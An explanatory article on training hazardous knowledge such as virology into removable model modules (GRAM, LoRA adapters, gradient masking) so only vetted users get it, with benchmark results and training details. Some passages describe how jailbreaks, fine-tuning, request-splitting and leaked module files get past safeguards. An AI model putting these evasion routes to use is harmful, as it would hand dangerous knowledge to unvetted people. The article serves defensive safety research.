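# Keeping hazardous knowledge in separate model modules for vetted users

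## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A large language model stores what it has learned in one set of numbers, its weights, and anyone who can use the model can in principle draw on whatever those weights encode. Since 2024, several research groups have worked on an alternative for knowledge that can do serious harm. They propose to train expertise such as advanced virology or attack techniques into a separate block of weights, called a module, which a developer can attach to the model or remove. Everyone gets the public model, which lacks the module, and vetted users can also use the full model, which includes it.

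A biosecurity laboratory working on vaccines might need a model that can discuss in detail how a virus infects human cells and escapes the immune system, but the developer doesn't want to offer the same help to the public. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* uses a case like this and names the obvious remedy, data filtering, which means leaving documents on the dangerous subject out of the training data. Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so separate versions for the laboratory and the public need two training runs, at a cost that Anthropic calls prohibitive for the largest models. The cost grows quickly with the number of sensitive subjects, since four subjects, each either present or absent, give 2⁴ = 16 possible versions. A module for each subject would in theory provide all 16 from one training run.

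### The dual-use dilemma

Virology is dual-use knowledge, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and often the same piece of information can serve either. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine designer and someone who wants to alter a virus to evade antibodies need the answer. The wording of the question does not reveal which of them is asking, and a user's claim to be a vaccine designer is weak evidence because anyone can type it.

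A developer who judges requests by their content alone will therefore refuse some legitimate researchers and answer some people who mean harm. Wybitul adds that attackers can exploit the second mistake by breaking a request that any system would refuse, such as how to make a virus evade immunity, into a series of ordinary-looking questions and assembling the answers themselves. Because none of these questions is a trick, better detection of trick prompts does not help much.

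Computer security has long handled similar problems with access control, which means deciding who may use a resource and checking that each user is allowed. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) connects the proposal to the principle of least privilege, under which each user gets only the permissions the task requires. A hospital applies this principle when it lets a cardiologist open patient records but doesn't let the finance office do so. The principle is harder to apply to a language model because the model's knowledge isn't stored in separate files, as a hospital's records are.

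### Why ordinary safeguards leave the knowledge in place

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, by which the network multiplies its input to produce an output. They are stored in large matrices whose rows are not labeled with subjects such as virology.

Pretraining sets most of these weights. The network receives a huge amount of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of text, the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In the usual procedure, any text can change any weight, so what the network learns from a virology paper is stored in the same weights as what it learns from a cooking site.

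Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on far less text, starting from the pretrained weights. It costs a small fraction of what pretraining does, so attackers can afford it too.

Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, largely by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and rewarding the answers that raters prefer. In refusal training, which is part of post-training, the developer adds examples in which the right response to a dangerous request is to decline.

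Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that look dangerous, while an output classifier is a separate program that screens the model's answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Neither removes hazardous knowledge, such as virology, from the model's weights, as Anthropic acknowledges of its own safeguards, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its defences) can still bring it out. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts from the harder case of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Users of such a model can choose not to run a classifier, and they can undo the refusal training with a little fine-tuning.

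Unlearning goes further by changing the weights of a trained model so that the model no longer shows certain knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed one such method and found that the model lost harmless knowledge along with the hazardous. It kept most of its college biology but lost much of its introductory virology. They concluded that a developer could serve the treated model to everyday users and the untreated one to approved users, including security professionals and virology researchers. This is the proposal in outline, except that the developer has to keep and run two complete models.

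A developer that runs its model on its own servers could control access without a module. It could keep one model and one classifier, and switch the classifier off for the laboratory's account. This would work well, and Wybitul regards classifiers as the more practical route and modules as a theoretical option. A module would add protection when the classifier fails, because a successful jailbreak has little to extract if the weights that answer the public hold no advanced virology. The argument for modules is stronger for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without a classifier. But attackers can also do more with open weights, since they can retrain the public model for as long as they like.

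### Adapters and the size of a module

The most familiar kind of module is an adapter, which a developer trains after the base model is finished, while the base model's own weights stay fixed. The commonest adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap way to fine-tune one large model for many tasks. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is

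$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. The number $r$, the rank, is small, so both matrices are thin, although their product has the full size of $W$.

Suppose $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, so it contains 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ contains 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, and $A$ contains the same number. The adapter therefore adds 131,072 numbers for this matrix, or 0.8% of the original.

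At the start of training every entry of $B$ is zero, so $BA$ is zero and the model behaves exactly as before. To remove the adapter later, the developer leaves out $BA$ or, if it has been merged into the weights, subtracts it to recover $W$. The developer can keep one base model in memory and switch between many adapters. In Hu and colleagues' example of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, an adapter reduces the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The small file is convenient for the developer but also easier to steal, since copying 35 megabytes takes seconds.

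An adapter adds $BA$ to an unchanged matrix $W$, so removing the adapter restores the base model and everything it contained. If pretraining included the virology literature, a virology adapter may improve the full model, but withholding the adapter doesn't keep that knowledge from the public. An adapter works for this scheme only if the base model lacks the hazardous knowledge.

Other designs build the separation into the model's training. GRAM (Roland and colleagues) gives each sensitive subject its own module from the start of pretraining, and REX (Jin and colleagues) moves knowledge out of a finished model into new, removable parts.

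### Where the module runs

An attacker's options depend on two choices. The developer may keep the module on its own servers and switch it on for authorised requests (a hosted module), or give the laboratory a file to run on its own machines (a shipped module). Separately, the public model may be closed, so outsiders can only send it prompts, or open-weight.

| | Hosted module | Shipped module |
|---|---|---|
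| **Closed public model** | Outsiders can try jailbreaks, stolen accounts or a break-in at the developer. | The module is useless without the base weights, so the laboratory receives the entire full model. A leak there exposes all of it. |
| **Open-weight public model** | Outsiders can fine-tune the public model on virology texts. The module itself stays on the servers. | Outsiders can fine-tune as well, and one leaked copy of the module fits every matching copy of the public model. |

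The last combination is the most exposed because, once the base weights are public, only the small file separates the public model from the full one, and nobody can recall the file after it has spread. A laboratory may still have good reasons to want the file, for instance if its rules forbid sending unpublished work to an outside server.

The published proposals mostly assume that the developer remains in control. Roland and colleagues describe a provider that decides which modules are active when a request arrives, and suggest deleting the dangerous modules before an open-weight release. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a larger system that includes REX, in which the developer keeps the parts it removes from the public model and so always has both versions.

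### How to tell whether a model lacks the knowledge

Much of the evidence about removal comes from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The published conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* describes 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge, because a public list of questions about how to build a weapon would itself be dangerous. Li and colleagues had specialists write questions about the research that precedes the dangerous knowledge, closely related topics, and single components of a larger whole. Specialists also removed questions they judged too sensitive to publish. The 122 biology questions removed this way later served as a check. Two models scored about the same on them as on the public questions, both before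 and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy tracks dangerous knowledge, though it comes from only two models and one unlearning method.

Guessing inflates the scores. If a model knows a share $p$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random from four options, its expected score is $p + (1-p)/4$, so a score of 40% corresponds to knowing a fifth of the answers. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, unlearning lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. By this rough arithmetic, the share of answers it could give without guessing fell from 54% to about 6%.

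According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack, but a high score does not mean a model is dangerous. Choosing the right option out of four is much easier than combining many pieces of knowledge into a working plan. The questions also do not test whether a model can help someone fix an experiment that keeps failing, which may be where a novice needs help most.

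Even the reassuring half of this reading has limits. A model can hold knowledge that doesn't appear in its test answers. The score also doesn't show how much a few hours of fine-tuning would raise it. Li and colleagues assembled their biology training texts from the papers behind the test questions, and Jin and colleagues use the same collection to mark what REX should move. Removal that targets the literature behind a test should do well on that test, but it is less clear how far it extends to the rest of virology.

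### Four conditions

For the laboratory to have its virology while the public does not, four things must hold.

1. The public model lacks the knowledge and cannot cheaply regain it.
2. The module restores the knowledge for those who have it.
3. Vetting admits the right people.
4. The module stays with them.

The word "cheaply" is needed because any model can be taught a missing subject. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with enough text and computing power could partly restore a subject even in a model that never saw it in training. The test is whether this would cost the attacker much more than the public model's help is worth to them. For some subjects, the first condition may be impossible to meet by any method. Roland and colleagues, like Anthropic, warn that some dangerous abilities may overlap too heavily with ordinary ones to be separated cleanly. For example, explaining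 cell biology well to students already requires some of the knowledge used in virology.

The second condition is easy to overlook because most research on removal measures only how much capability is lost. If the laboratory gets back a model that is mediocre at virology, the developer has only built an expensive version of data filtering. Jin and colleagues include this condition in their list of requirements: removal should be thorough and do little damage to other abilities, authorised users should still get the full capability, and the public model should stay safe after others fine-tune it. Their list covers the first two conditions but leaves out vetting and leaks, which depend more on institutions and security than on training, so machine-learning experiments offer little evidence about them.

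A failure of vetting is also worse when the developer ships the module to users instead of hosting it. If a user turns out to be an impostor, the developer can close their account on a hosted module but can't take back a file they already have.

### Where the idea came from

The first versions were meant more to protect secrets than to restrict knowledge of weapons. In July 2024, *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (Özgür and Uygun, 2024) sketched a model for military and company documents with a separate component for each combination of role and NATO clearance level, 20 in its example, and a filter that consults only the components the user may see. It included no experiments. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman and Van Durme), presented that October, tested a system with one LoRA adapter for each group of documents under the same access rule. The same year, *Gradient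 Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) showed on small models that a developer can steer chosen knowledge into a chosen part of a network during training and then delete that part. In 2025 Wybitul, one of the *Gradient Routing* researchers, combined these ideas by proposing expert modules for dangerous subjects that open only to users with verified credentials, and described the proposal as entirely theoretical. Experiments aimed at this use followed in 2026, with GRAM on models of up to 5 billion weights trained from scratch and REX on three existing open-weight models. Anthropic, whose researchers developed GRAM with the company AE Studio, calls the results preliminary and says it has not applied the method to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

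## How is a removable module trained from the start?

Before pretraining a model with a removable module, the developer labels which documents belong to each sensitive subject. During training, these labels determine which weights can learn from each document.

Roland and colleagues tried two ways of training a removable module from the start, using models with about 800 million weights. Their general data came to 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, program code and a small sample of scientific papers. They set aside four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp), each with about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. Lisp is harmless and stood in for a company's private code. They labeled each document by its source, so a virology paper from the Europe PMC archive counted as virology. They removed Lisp from the general code but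 mention no similar filter for web pages about viruses, which presumably stayed in the general data.

The scientific papers in the general data served as a control. Without them, a virology module could have improved its predictions just by learning the format of papers, such as citations and section headings, and the researchers would have mistaken this for knowledge of virology.

### Adapters on a filtered base

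The simpler route uses standard tools. The developer pretrains an ordinary model on the general data alone, and this becomes the public model. The developer then freezes its weights and trains a separate LoRA adapter for each subject, using the documents that pretraining left out.

The adapters in this experiment were fairly large. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. In the 800M model, the MLP multiplies the 1,600 numbers that represent a token by one matrix to get 6,400 intermediate values, or neurons, and then uses a second matrix to turn these into 1,600 numbers again. Roland and colleagues attached adapters of rank 128 to these two matrices and did not attach any to the attention part. The adapter for each matrix has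 128 × (1,600 + 6,400) = 1,024,000 weights. With two matrices in each of 24 layers, the virology adapter has about 49.2 million weights, a tenth as many as the MLPs themselves.

For every batch of virology papers, the training program also runs a batch of general text with the adapter switched on, a practice known as rehearsal. Freezing the base protects the public model but not the full model, because an attached adapter changes the output for every input, including a request to tidy up an email. Training only on virology papers wouldn't penalize an adapter that ruined emails. With general text in the mix, a change that improves virology but damages ordinary writing raises the error on the next general batch, and training adjusts the adapter to reduce that error.

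Rehearsal uses up training that could have gone to the special subject. Roland and colleagues measured this trade-off on much smaller models, with 26 million weights, trained on computer-generated children's stories. Each story had one of 48 topics, and they treated four, including alien encounters, as special. They report results as a compute ratio, the share of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss (average prediction error). The ordinary model trains on everything and scores 1.0, so a ratio of 0.5 means a model predicts as well as the ordinary one did halfway through training. As the researchers raised the share of general text, the ratio on general stories rose from 0.82 to 0.90, while the ratio on the adapters' own topics fell from 1.06 to 0.90. With the adapters off, the ratio on the special topics stayed at about 0.7 throughout, as expected, because the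 base never trained on them.

### GRAM puts the modules in before training

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) are present from the first training step. In every layer, four small MLPs sit beside the main one, which Roland and colleagues call the core. The output of this part of the layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the list of numbers that represents the incoming token, $E_1$ is the core, and $E_2$ to $E_5$ are the small blocks for the four subjects, so $N$ is 5. Each $m_i$ is 1 if block $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on, so $m_1$ is always 1. If virology is block 2, a vetted virologist's model has $m_2 = 1$. In the public model, $m_2$ to $m_5$ are all 0.

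The virology module consists of the virology blocks in all 24 layers, and one switch controls them all. Each block has 640 neurons, a tenth of the core's 6,400, and the whole module has 49.2 million weights, the same as the adapter. Because each layer adds the outputs of its core and active blocks, a core with one module on is equivalent to a single MLP with 7,040 neurons, and the developer can remove the last 640.

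GRAM resembles a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks, called experts, but GRAM has no router. During training, the label on the text determines the switch settings. Afterwards, the developer sets the switches according to what the user may access. Training uses only switch values of 0 and 1, though a finished module also works at values in between. When Roland and colleagues gradually raised a switch from 0 to 1, performance rose steadily on the module's subject and stayed flat on general text.

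### What happens to one batch of each kind

Suppose the next batch consists of virology papers, and one contains the phrase "HSV-1 latency", which refers to a herpes virus lying dormant. During the forward pass, when the network turns the text into predictions, the shared weights and the virology module are on and the other three modules are off. In each layer, the shared weights and the virology module's block process the same input, and the layer adds their outputs. The last layer produces probabilities for the token after "HSV-1", and the training program compares them with the actual next token.

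The backward pass works from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for each weight, which is how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The program always uses these gradients to update the virology module. With probability $p_{as}$, it also updates the shared weights, which include the core, attention and token embeddings. Otherwise it leaves them all unchanged. The error signal has to pass through the shared weights even when they aren't updated, because a virology block in layer 3 affects the prediction only through the layers above it.

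If the next batch consists of web pages, the program always updates the shared weights. It usually keeps all four modules off, but with probability $p_{cr}$ it switches on one module at random and updates that module too, so the virology module, for example, learns a little from pages on unrelated topics such as cooking.

### The three settings

In the 800M model, auxiliary spread ($p_{as}$) is 0.5, so of 1,000 virology batches, all train the virology module and about 500 also train the shared weights. Core robustness ($p_{cr}$) is 0.2, so of 1,000 general batches, all train the shared weights and about 200 also switch on a random module, or about 50 for each of the four modules.

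Anthropic's account for general readers describes a stricter rule, in which the general weights are temporarily frozen during training on virology text so that only the virology module learns from it. In the paper's 800M model, this is true of about half the virology batches. The public model may therefore retain some virology knowledge after the developer removes the module, because its weights have trained on part of the virology literature. In the adapter route, the base never trains on any document labelled as virology.

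The reason to let the shared weights learn from virology at all is that both the full model and the general model get better. Roland and colleagues tried the whole range of $p_{as}$ on the children's stories:

| Compute ratio on | $p_{as} = 0$ | $p_{as} = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Special topics, module on | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Special topics, module off | 0.69 | 0.89 |

The last row shows that if the shared weights learn from every special batch, the public model keeps much of the knowledge that was meant to be removed with the module. No value of $p_{as}$ gives the best result in all three rows, so a developer has to choose how much quality to give up for separation. Even when $p_{as}$ is 0, the score on the withheld topics is 0.69, because a model trained on thousands of other children's stories can predict most of the words in a story about aliens.

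Core robustness serves the same purpose as rehearsal does for adapters. When the researchers set $p_{cr}$ to 0, the modules never trained on general stories, and the model scored 0.98 on those stories with all modules off but only 0.87 with one on. With values between 0.4 and 0.8, both scores were about 0.93. At 1, some module was always on during training, and the core came to depend on having one, so the public model, which has all modules off, scored only 0.79. Roland and colleagues recommend 0.2 to 0.5 for $p_{cr}$ and 0.3 to 0.5 for $p_{as}$.

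The remaining setting, the auxiliary factor $p_{af}$, controls how often the program draws text from each special subject. It was 4 for Lisp and 3 for the other three subjects, so the program drew virology text three times as often as its share of the data would imply. It drew general text slightly less often to keep the total computation the same.

The modules needed this help because their own topics fill few batches. A batch holds 672 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 688,128 tokens, so 40 million tokens of virology fill only about 58 batches, or about 174 if they are drawn three times as often. The run also includes more than 22,000 general batches. If a fifth of them switch on one of four modules, the virology module trains on about 1,100 batches of general text, roughly six times its number of virology batches.

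Part of the difficulty came from how the program assembled a batch. A large batch doesn't fit in memory, so the program splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before changing any weights. In the 800M run, all the micro-batches in a batch followed the same routing. A batch can instead mix general and special micro-batches, but then the program has to keep the gradient from a web page out of the virology module's total. Roland and colleagues do this by running the module on a detached copy of its weights. The copy gives the same output and lets the error signal through to earlier layers, but the module itself collects no gradient.

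In a test at 200 million weights with $p_{af}$ at 1, mixing the micro-batches raised the compute ratio for subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 when their module was on. With the modules off, the ratio hardly changed (0.70 and 0.69). The test ran each version only once, but the difference is large, and Roland and colleagues now believe that GRAM needs no extra draws of the special subjects if batches are mixed.

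### Gradient routing and selective masking

GRAM's training rule is a form of the gradient routing that Cloud and colleagues introduced. Ordinary training passes the error signal backwards along every connection in the network. Gradient routing multiplies the signal on each connection by a number that depends on the text:

$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

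Here $L$ is the loss, $v$ is any value the network computes, and the sum runs over the values $u$ that the network computes directly from $v$. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is the ordinary chain rule. If an $\alpha$ is 0, no learning signal passes along that connection for that text. The forward pass stays the same, so the network can use all its weights to make a prediction even when training on that text updates only some of them.

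Cloud and colleagues tried this on virology in a model with 700 million weights. They picked 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", and steered what the model learned from them into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on virology papers by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, so the rest of the network evidently used them for much more than virology. A short round of training on web text repaired most of the general damage. After retraining on two virology documents, the loss on virology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. So the method had moved some virology knowledge into the chosen neurons, although retraining on two documents is a very weak attack.

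*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addressed the damage with a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM). The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology run through the whole network but change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the program sets the reserved weights to zero during the forward pass, which trains the network to work without them. The remaining articles update all the weights, in case some contain biology that the labels missed.

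SGTM also blocks the signal at a different point. Cloud and colleagues blocked it at the neurons' outputs, which also cut it off from earlier layers that should have received it. Their block also failed to stop updates to the matrix that leads out of a neuron, because that matrix's gradient depends on the neuron's output and the error further on, and the block changes neither. Shilov and colleagues instead compute all the gradients normally, then set those of the protected weights to zero. The change made a large difference on Wikipedia. The older method finished at about the level that a model trained without the biology articles had reached after 20% of its training. With the biology weights removed, SGTM did as well on general knowledge as a model trained with about 5% less compute.

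The strict version of SGTM is weak at biology even with its biology weights in place, which matters more for vetted users than for the public. It was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, because a few reserved neurons and one attention head had to learn nearly all of it. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more neurons and let biology articles change some of the shared weights, that figure rose to 70%. With the biology weights removed, it was about 12%, compared with about 5% for a model trained on filtered data. GRAM involves the same kind of compromise when $p_{as}$ is above zero, and its modules are also much wider, at a tenth of the core instead of a sixty-fourth of the layer.

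GRAM also adopts SGTM's use of a separate optimiser for each module. The optimiser is the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes. Common optimisers keep a running average of past gradients, so they may keep changing a weight even when its current gradient is zero. With separate optimisers, the program can skip the update for a frozen part.

Both earlier papers also address incomplete labels. Cloud and colleagues conjectured that once a group of neurons has specialised in a subject, most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject also goes into those neurons, because they already reduce the error on such text and leave less for other weights to learn. Shilov and colleagues tested this effect, called absorption, on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million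 tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Filtering would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. The result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to virology, which shares most of its vocabulary with the rest of biology, whereas Spanish differs from English in almost every word.

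GRAM can use absorption by switching on and updating every module whenever a batch has no label. An adapter on a filtered base model has no equivalent, because the base model learns from unlabelled virology data during pretraining.

### Why the modules need a shared core

An older design, proposed in *DEMix Layers* (2021), has no core. It replaces the MLP in each layer with a set of experts, one for each domain of text, which a developer can mix, add or remove. The experts are all the same size, and in the basic training scheme each text passes only through the expert for its own domain. The experiments used a few large domains, and the paper leaves open how well the method would work with many small ones.

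Dangerous subjects are small domains, so a DEMix expert has little text to learn from. In Roland and colleagues' tests on children's stories, DEMix reached a compute ratio of only 0.18 on the special topics, against 0.95 for GRAM. A DEMix expert for alien stories has to learn grammar, names and plot from alien stories alone, whereas a GRAM module adds to a core that has already learned them. DEMix also did badly on the general stories, at 0.25, which a shortage of text can't explain, possibly because the expert for 44 topics is no larger than the expert for one. Roland and colleagues left DEMix out of their tests on real dual-use data, so the comparison rests on their own version of it in one small setting.

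Cloud and colleagues had found another problem with separate experts. They trained a model on stories, with one expert for those that mention forests or trees and one for everything else. Unless every forest story was labelled, deleting the forest expert made the model better at forest stories. The general expert had trained on the unlabelled forest stories and a much larger body of other text, and it had become better at forest stories than the forest expert. Absorption can't occur in this design because the forest expert is switched off whenever the model trains on an unlabelled story.

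### What training costs

Roland and colleagues compared the methods on five versions of the model, one with no special subject and four with one subject each. Data filtering takes five training runs, while the adapter route and GRAM each take as much computation as one run. Fine-tuning a full copy of the filtered base for each subject also fits within the computation of one run, but the developer then has five complete models to store and serve.

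| | Training compute for five versions | What the developer stores | To get all 16 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data filtering** | 5 runs | 5 models | 16 runs |
| **Fine-tuned copies** | 1 run | 5 models | 11 more copies to train |
| **Adapters on a filtered base** | 1 run | 1 model, 4 adapters | No more training |
| **GRAM** | 1 run | 1 model, 4 modules | No more training |

In the GRAM run, the modules add between 1% and 2% to the training computation, because an active module increases the weights in use by about 6% and a module is active in fewer than a quarter of the batches. To keep the comparison fair, Roland and colleagues shortened the training of both modular methods so that their total computation matched the ordinary model's. The modules add proportionally more to storage. Four modules of 49.2 million weights each add 197 million weights, about a quarter of the base model's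 size, although a user with access to one subject needs only one module.

The entries for 16 combinations depend on modules working together, but training never switches on more than one at a time. A virologist who also needs nuclear physics therefore gets a model whose active modules were never trained together. GRAM handled such combinations better than the adapters did. Adding subjects doesn't raise the cost of a training run much, and Roland and colleagues trained story models with up to 20 modules without a collapse in general performance.

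The single run covers only pretraining. Roland and colleagues call post-training an open problem for GRAM because nobody knows whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation. If each combination of modules needed its own post-training and safety tests, much of the saving could disappear, since a developer would have to prepare 16 versions of the model instead of one. Roland and colleagues also expect that putting GRAM into a production system would take significant effort. Adapters have an advantage here because most developers already have the tools for them.

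Both routes require the developer to name the sensitive subjects before pretraining. If the developer later discovers that a branch of chemistry is more dangerous than anyone thought, the shared weights will already contain that knowledge. The developer must then either do another training run or use a method that works on the finished model, such as REX.

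## Is an ordinary adapter enough?

GRAM takes more engineering than an adapter, and is worth it only if building the module in during pretraining gives vetted users something that an adapter added afterwards can't. Roland and colleagues found little difference between the two for a user who needs a single subject. GRAM did better when several modules ran together, and adapters may also do worse than GRAM on subjects with far more text than these experiments used.

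### How the compute ratio works

Roland and colleagues judge a model by its loss on text that it hasn't seen. Loss falls fast early in training and slowly near the end, so the same gap in loss can correspond to a little training or a lot. The compute ratio avoids this by measuring the amount of training instead of loss.

To calculate it, the researchers measure the loss of the ordinary model, or baseline, on each subject about 100 times during its training and fit a curve to the results:

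$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

Here $s$ is the number of training steps, and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted separately for each subject. Solving for $s$ gives the step at which the baseline had a particular loss $\ell$:

$$L^{-1}(\ell) = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0$$

The compute ratio of a model $M$ on a subject $D$ is then

$$\mathrm{CR}(M, D) = \frac{L^{-1}\big(\ell(M, D)\big)}{L^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{\text{baseline}}, D)\big)}$$

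For example, the 800M model with its virology adapter switched on scored 0.951 on virology, which means it predicted virology papers about as well as the baseline did at step 22,300 of about 23,400. Scores above 1 are extrapolations from the fitted curve, which continues past the end of the baseline's run.

The ratio magnifies small differences in loss. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $s_0$ is negligible. A loss 1% above the baseline's then gives a ratio of $1.01^{-10}$, or about 0.91, and a loss 2% above it gives 0.82. A score of 0.9 may therefore reflect a difference too small for a user to notice.

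### Children's stories

The first comparison used the 26M story models, with deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions as the four special topics. Roland and colleagues ran each method three times with different random seeds.

| Compute ratio on | General stories | Special topic, module on |
|---|---|---|
| **Data filtering** | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| **GRAM** | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| **LoRA adapters** | 0.84 | 0.93 |
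| **Fine-tuned copies** | 0.87 | 1.03 |

The margins of error are between 0.01 and 0.03, so the adapters were about as good as GRAM on their own topics. They were clearly worse on general stories, but I doubt their low rank is the main reason. The fine-tuned copies have no such limit, since every weight can change, and they scored only 0.87.

A better explanation is that both methods split one training budget between the base model and a second phase. The special topics make up about a twelfth of the stories, and each batch of them came with two batches of general stories as rehearsal, so the second phase took roughly a quarter of all training. Training of the base model stopped early to make room for it. In the 800M experiment, the second phase took only about 2.5% of training, and the gap nearly disappeared.

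Sample stories give some idea of what the scores mean. In one prompt, a character called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound outside his home. With GRAM's alien module on, the story continues with him finding a small glowing alien. With the alien adapter on, he finds a ship hovering above the house, and an alien steps out.

### Virology and the other real subjects

The 800M experiment on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp is closer to the intended use. Roland and colleagues report these averages, again over three runs:

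| Compute ratio on | General text | Sensitive subject, module on |
|---|---|---|
| **Data filtering** | 0.992 ± 0.047 | 0.824 ± 0.085 |
| **GRAM** | 0.959 ± 0.042 | 0.965 ± 0.024 |
| **LoRA adapters** | 0.947 ± 0.052 | 0.979 ± 0.026 |

An ordinary adapter restored knowledge of the subjects as well as GRAM did, with less repetition of the sensitive text. Only the Lisp text was sampled extra during adapter training, at twice the usual rate.

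Both kinds of module also beat data filtering on the sensitive subjects, which is odd because filtering is supposed to be the ideal they approximate. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM benefits from training on all four subjects, because what it learns from one may help with another. That can't explain the adapters' results, since each one was trained on only one subject and general text.

Part of the advantage probably comes from how the program assembled batches. At this size, the baseline trained on batches that mixed general and special text, but the filtered models did not. In the test at 200 million weights, unmixed batches alone lowered an ordinary model's score on the special subjects from 1.00 to 0.76. At 5 billion weights, where every method used mixed batches, the filtered model scored 1.01 on virology. So I would not conclude that modules teach a subject better than filtering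 does.

Mixed batches also change how GRAM compares with adapters. In the 200M test, with mixing and no extra draws, GRAM scored 0.99 on general text and 1.11 on the special subjects, while adapters scored 0.94 and 0.90. This is the best evidence that GRAM may be better even for a single subject, but it comes from one run of each method.

The results on general text and virology held up as the models grew:

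| Model size | General text: filtering | GRAM | Adapters | Virology: filtering | GRAM | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50M** | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| **200M** | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| **2B** | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| **5B** | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 1.51 | 1.05 |

GRAM's score of 1.51 is an accident of its training settings. At 5 billion weights, Roland and colleagues switched GRAM to mixed batches but kept the extra virology draws that had compensated for unmixed batches. They expect a better setting to bring the score close to those of the other methods. On general text, adapters trailed GRAM by only 0.01 to 0.02 at all seven sizes tested.

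In a further test with 100M-parameter models, Roland and colleagues trained small MLPs and LoRA adapters in two ways, by GRAM's method and on top of a finished base model. The training method affected the scores, but the module's shape (MLP or LoRA) hardly did. A developer could therefore build GRAM with LoRA-shaped modules and expect similar results, at least with this amount of text.

### How much an adapter can learn

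Roland and colleagues warn that their experiment favours LoRA, because each subject has little text and the models train on the data only once. A real virology module might have to learn from billions of tokens, and an adapter can hold only a limited amount of information.

The warning is based on older work. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, on 164 short programming problems. Full fine-tuning scored 26.3%. The best adapter, with a rank of 256, scored 22.4%, about what full fine-tuning had achieved after 4 billion tokens. The gap grew with more data. It was wider on school-level mathematics problems, where LoRA scored 20.3% and full fine-tuning 29.3%.

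On a much smaller set of programming questions and answers, with 73 million tokens, however, an adapter of rank 256 matched full fine-tuning at about 50%, though one of rank 16 reached only 36% after four passes through the data. Roland and colleagues' subjects, with 40 million tokens each, are much closer in size to this set than to the 20 billion tokens of code.

Adapters also did less damage to the model's other abilities than full fine-tuning did. After training on the 20 billion tokens of code, the model with an adapter averaged 61.7% on three tests of common sense, language and school science, while the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5%. Keeping those general abilities is useful to a virologist who also needs help with emails and grant applications.

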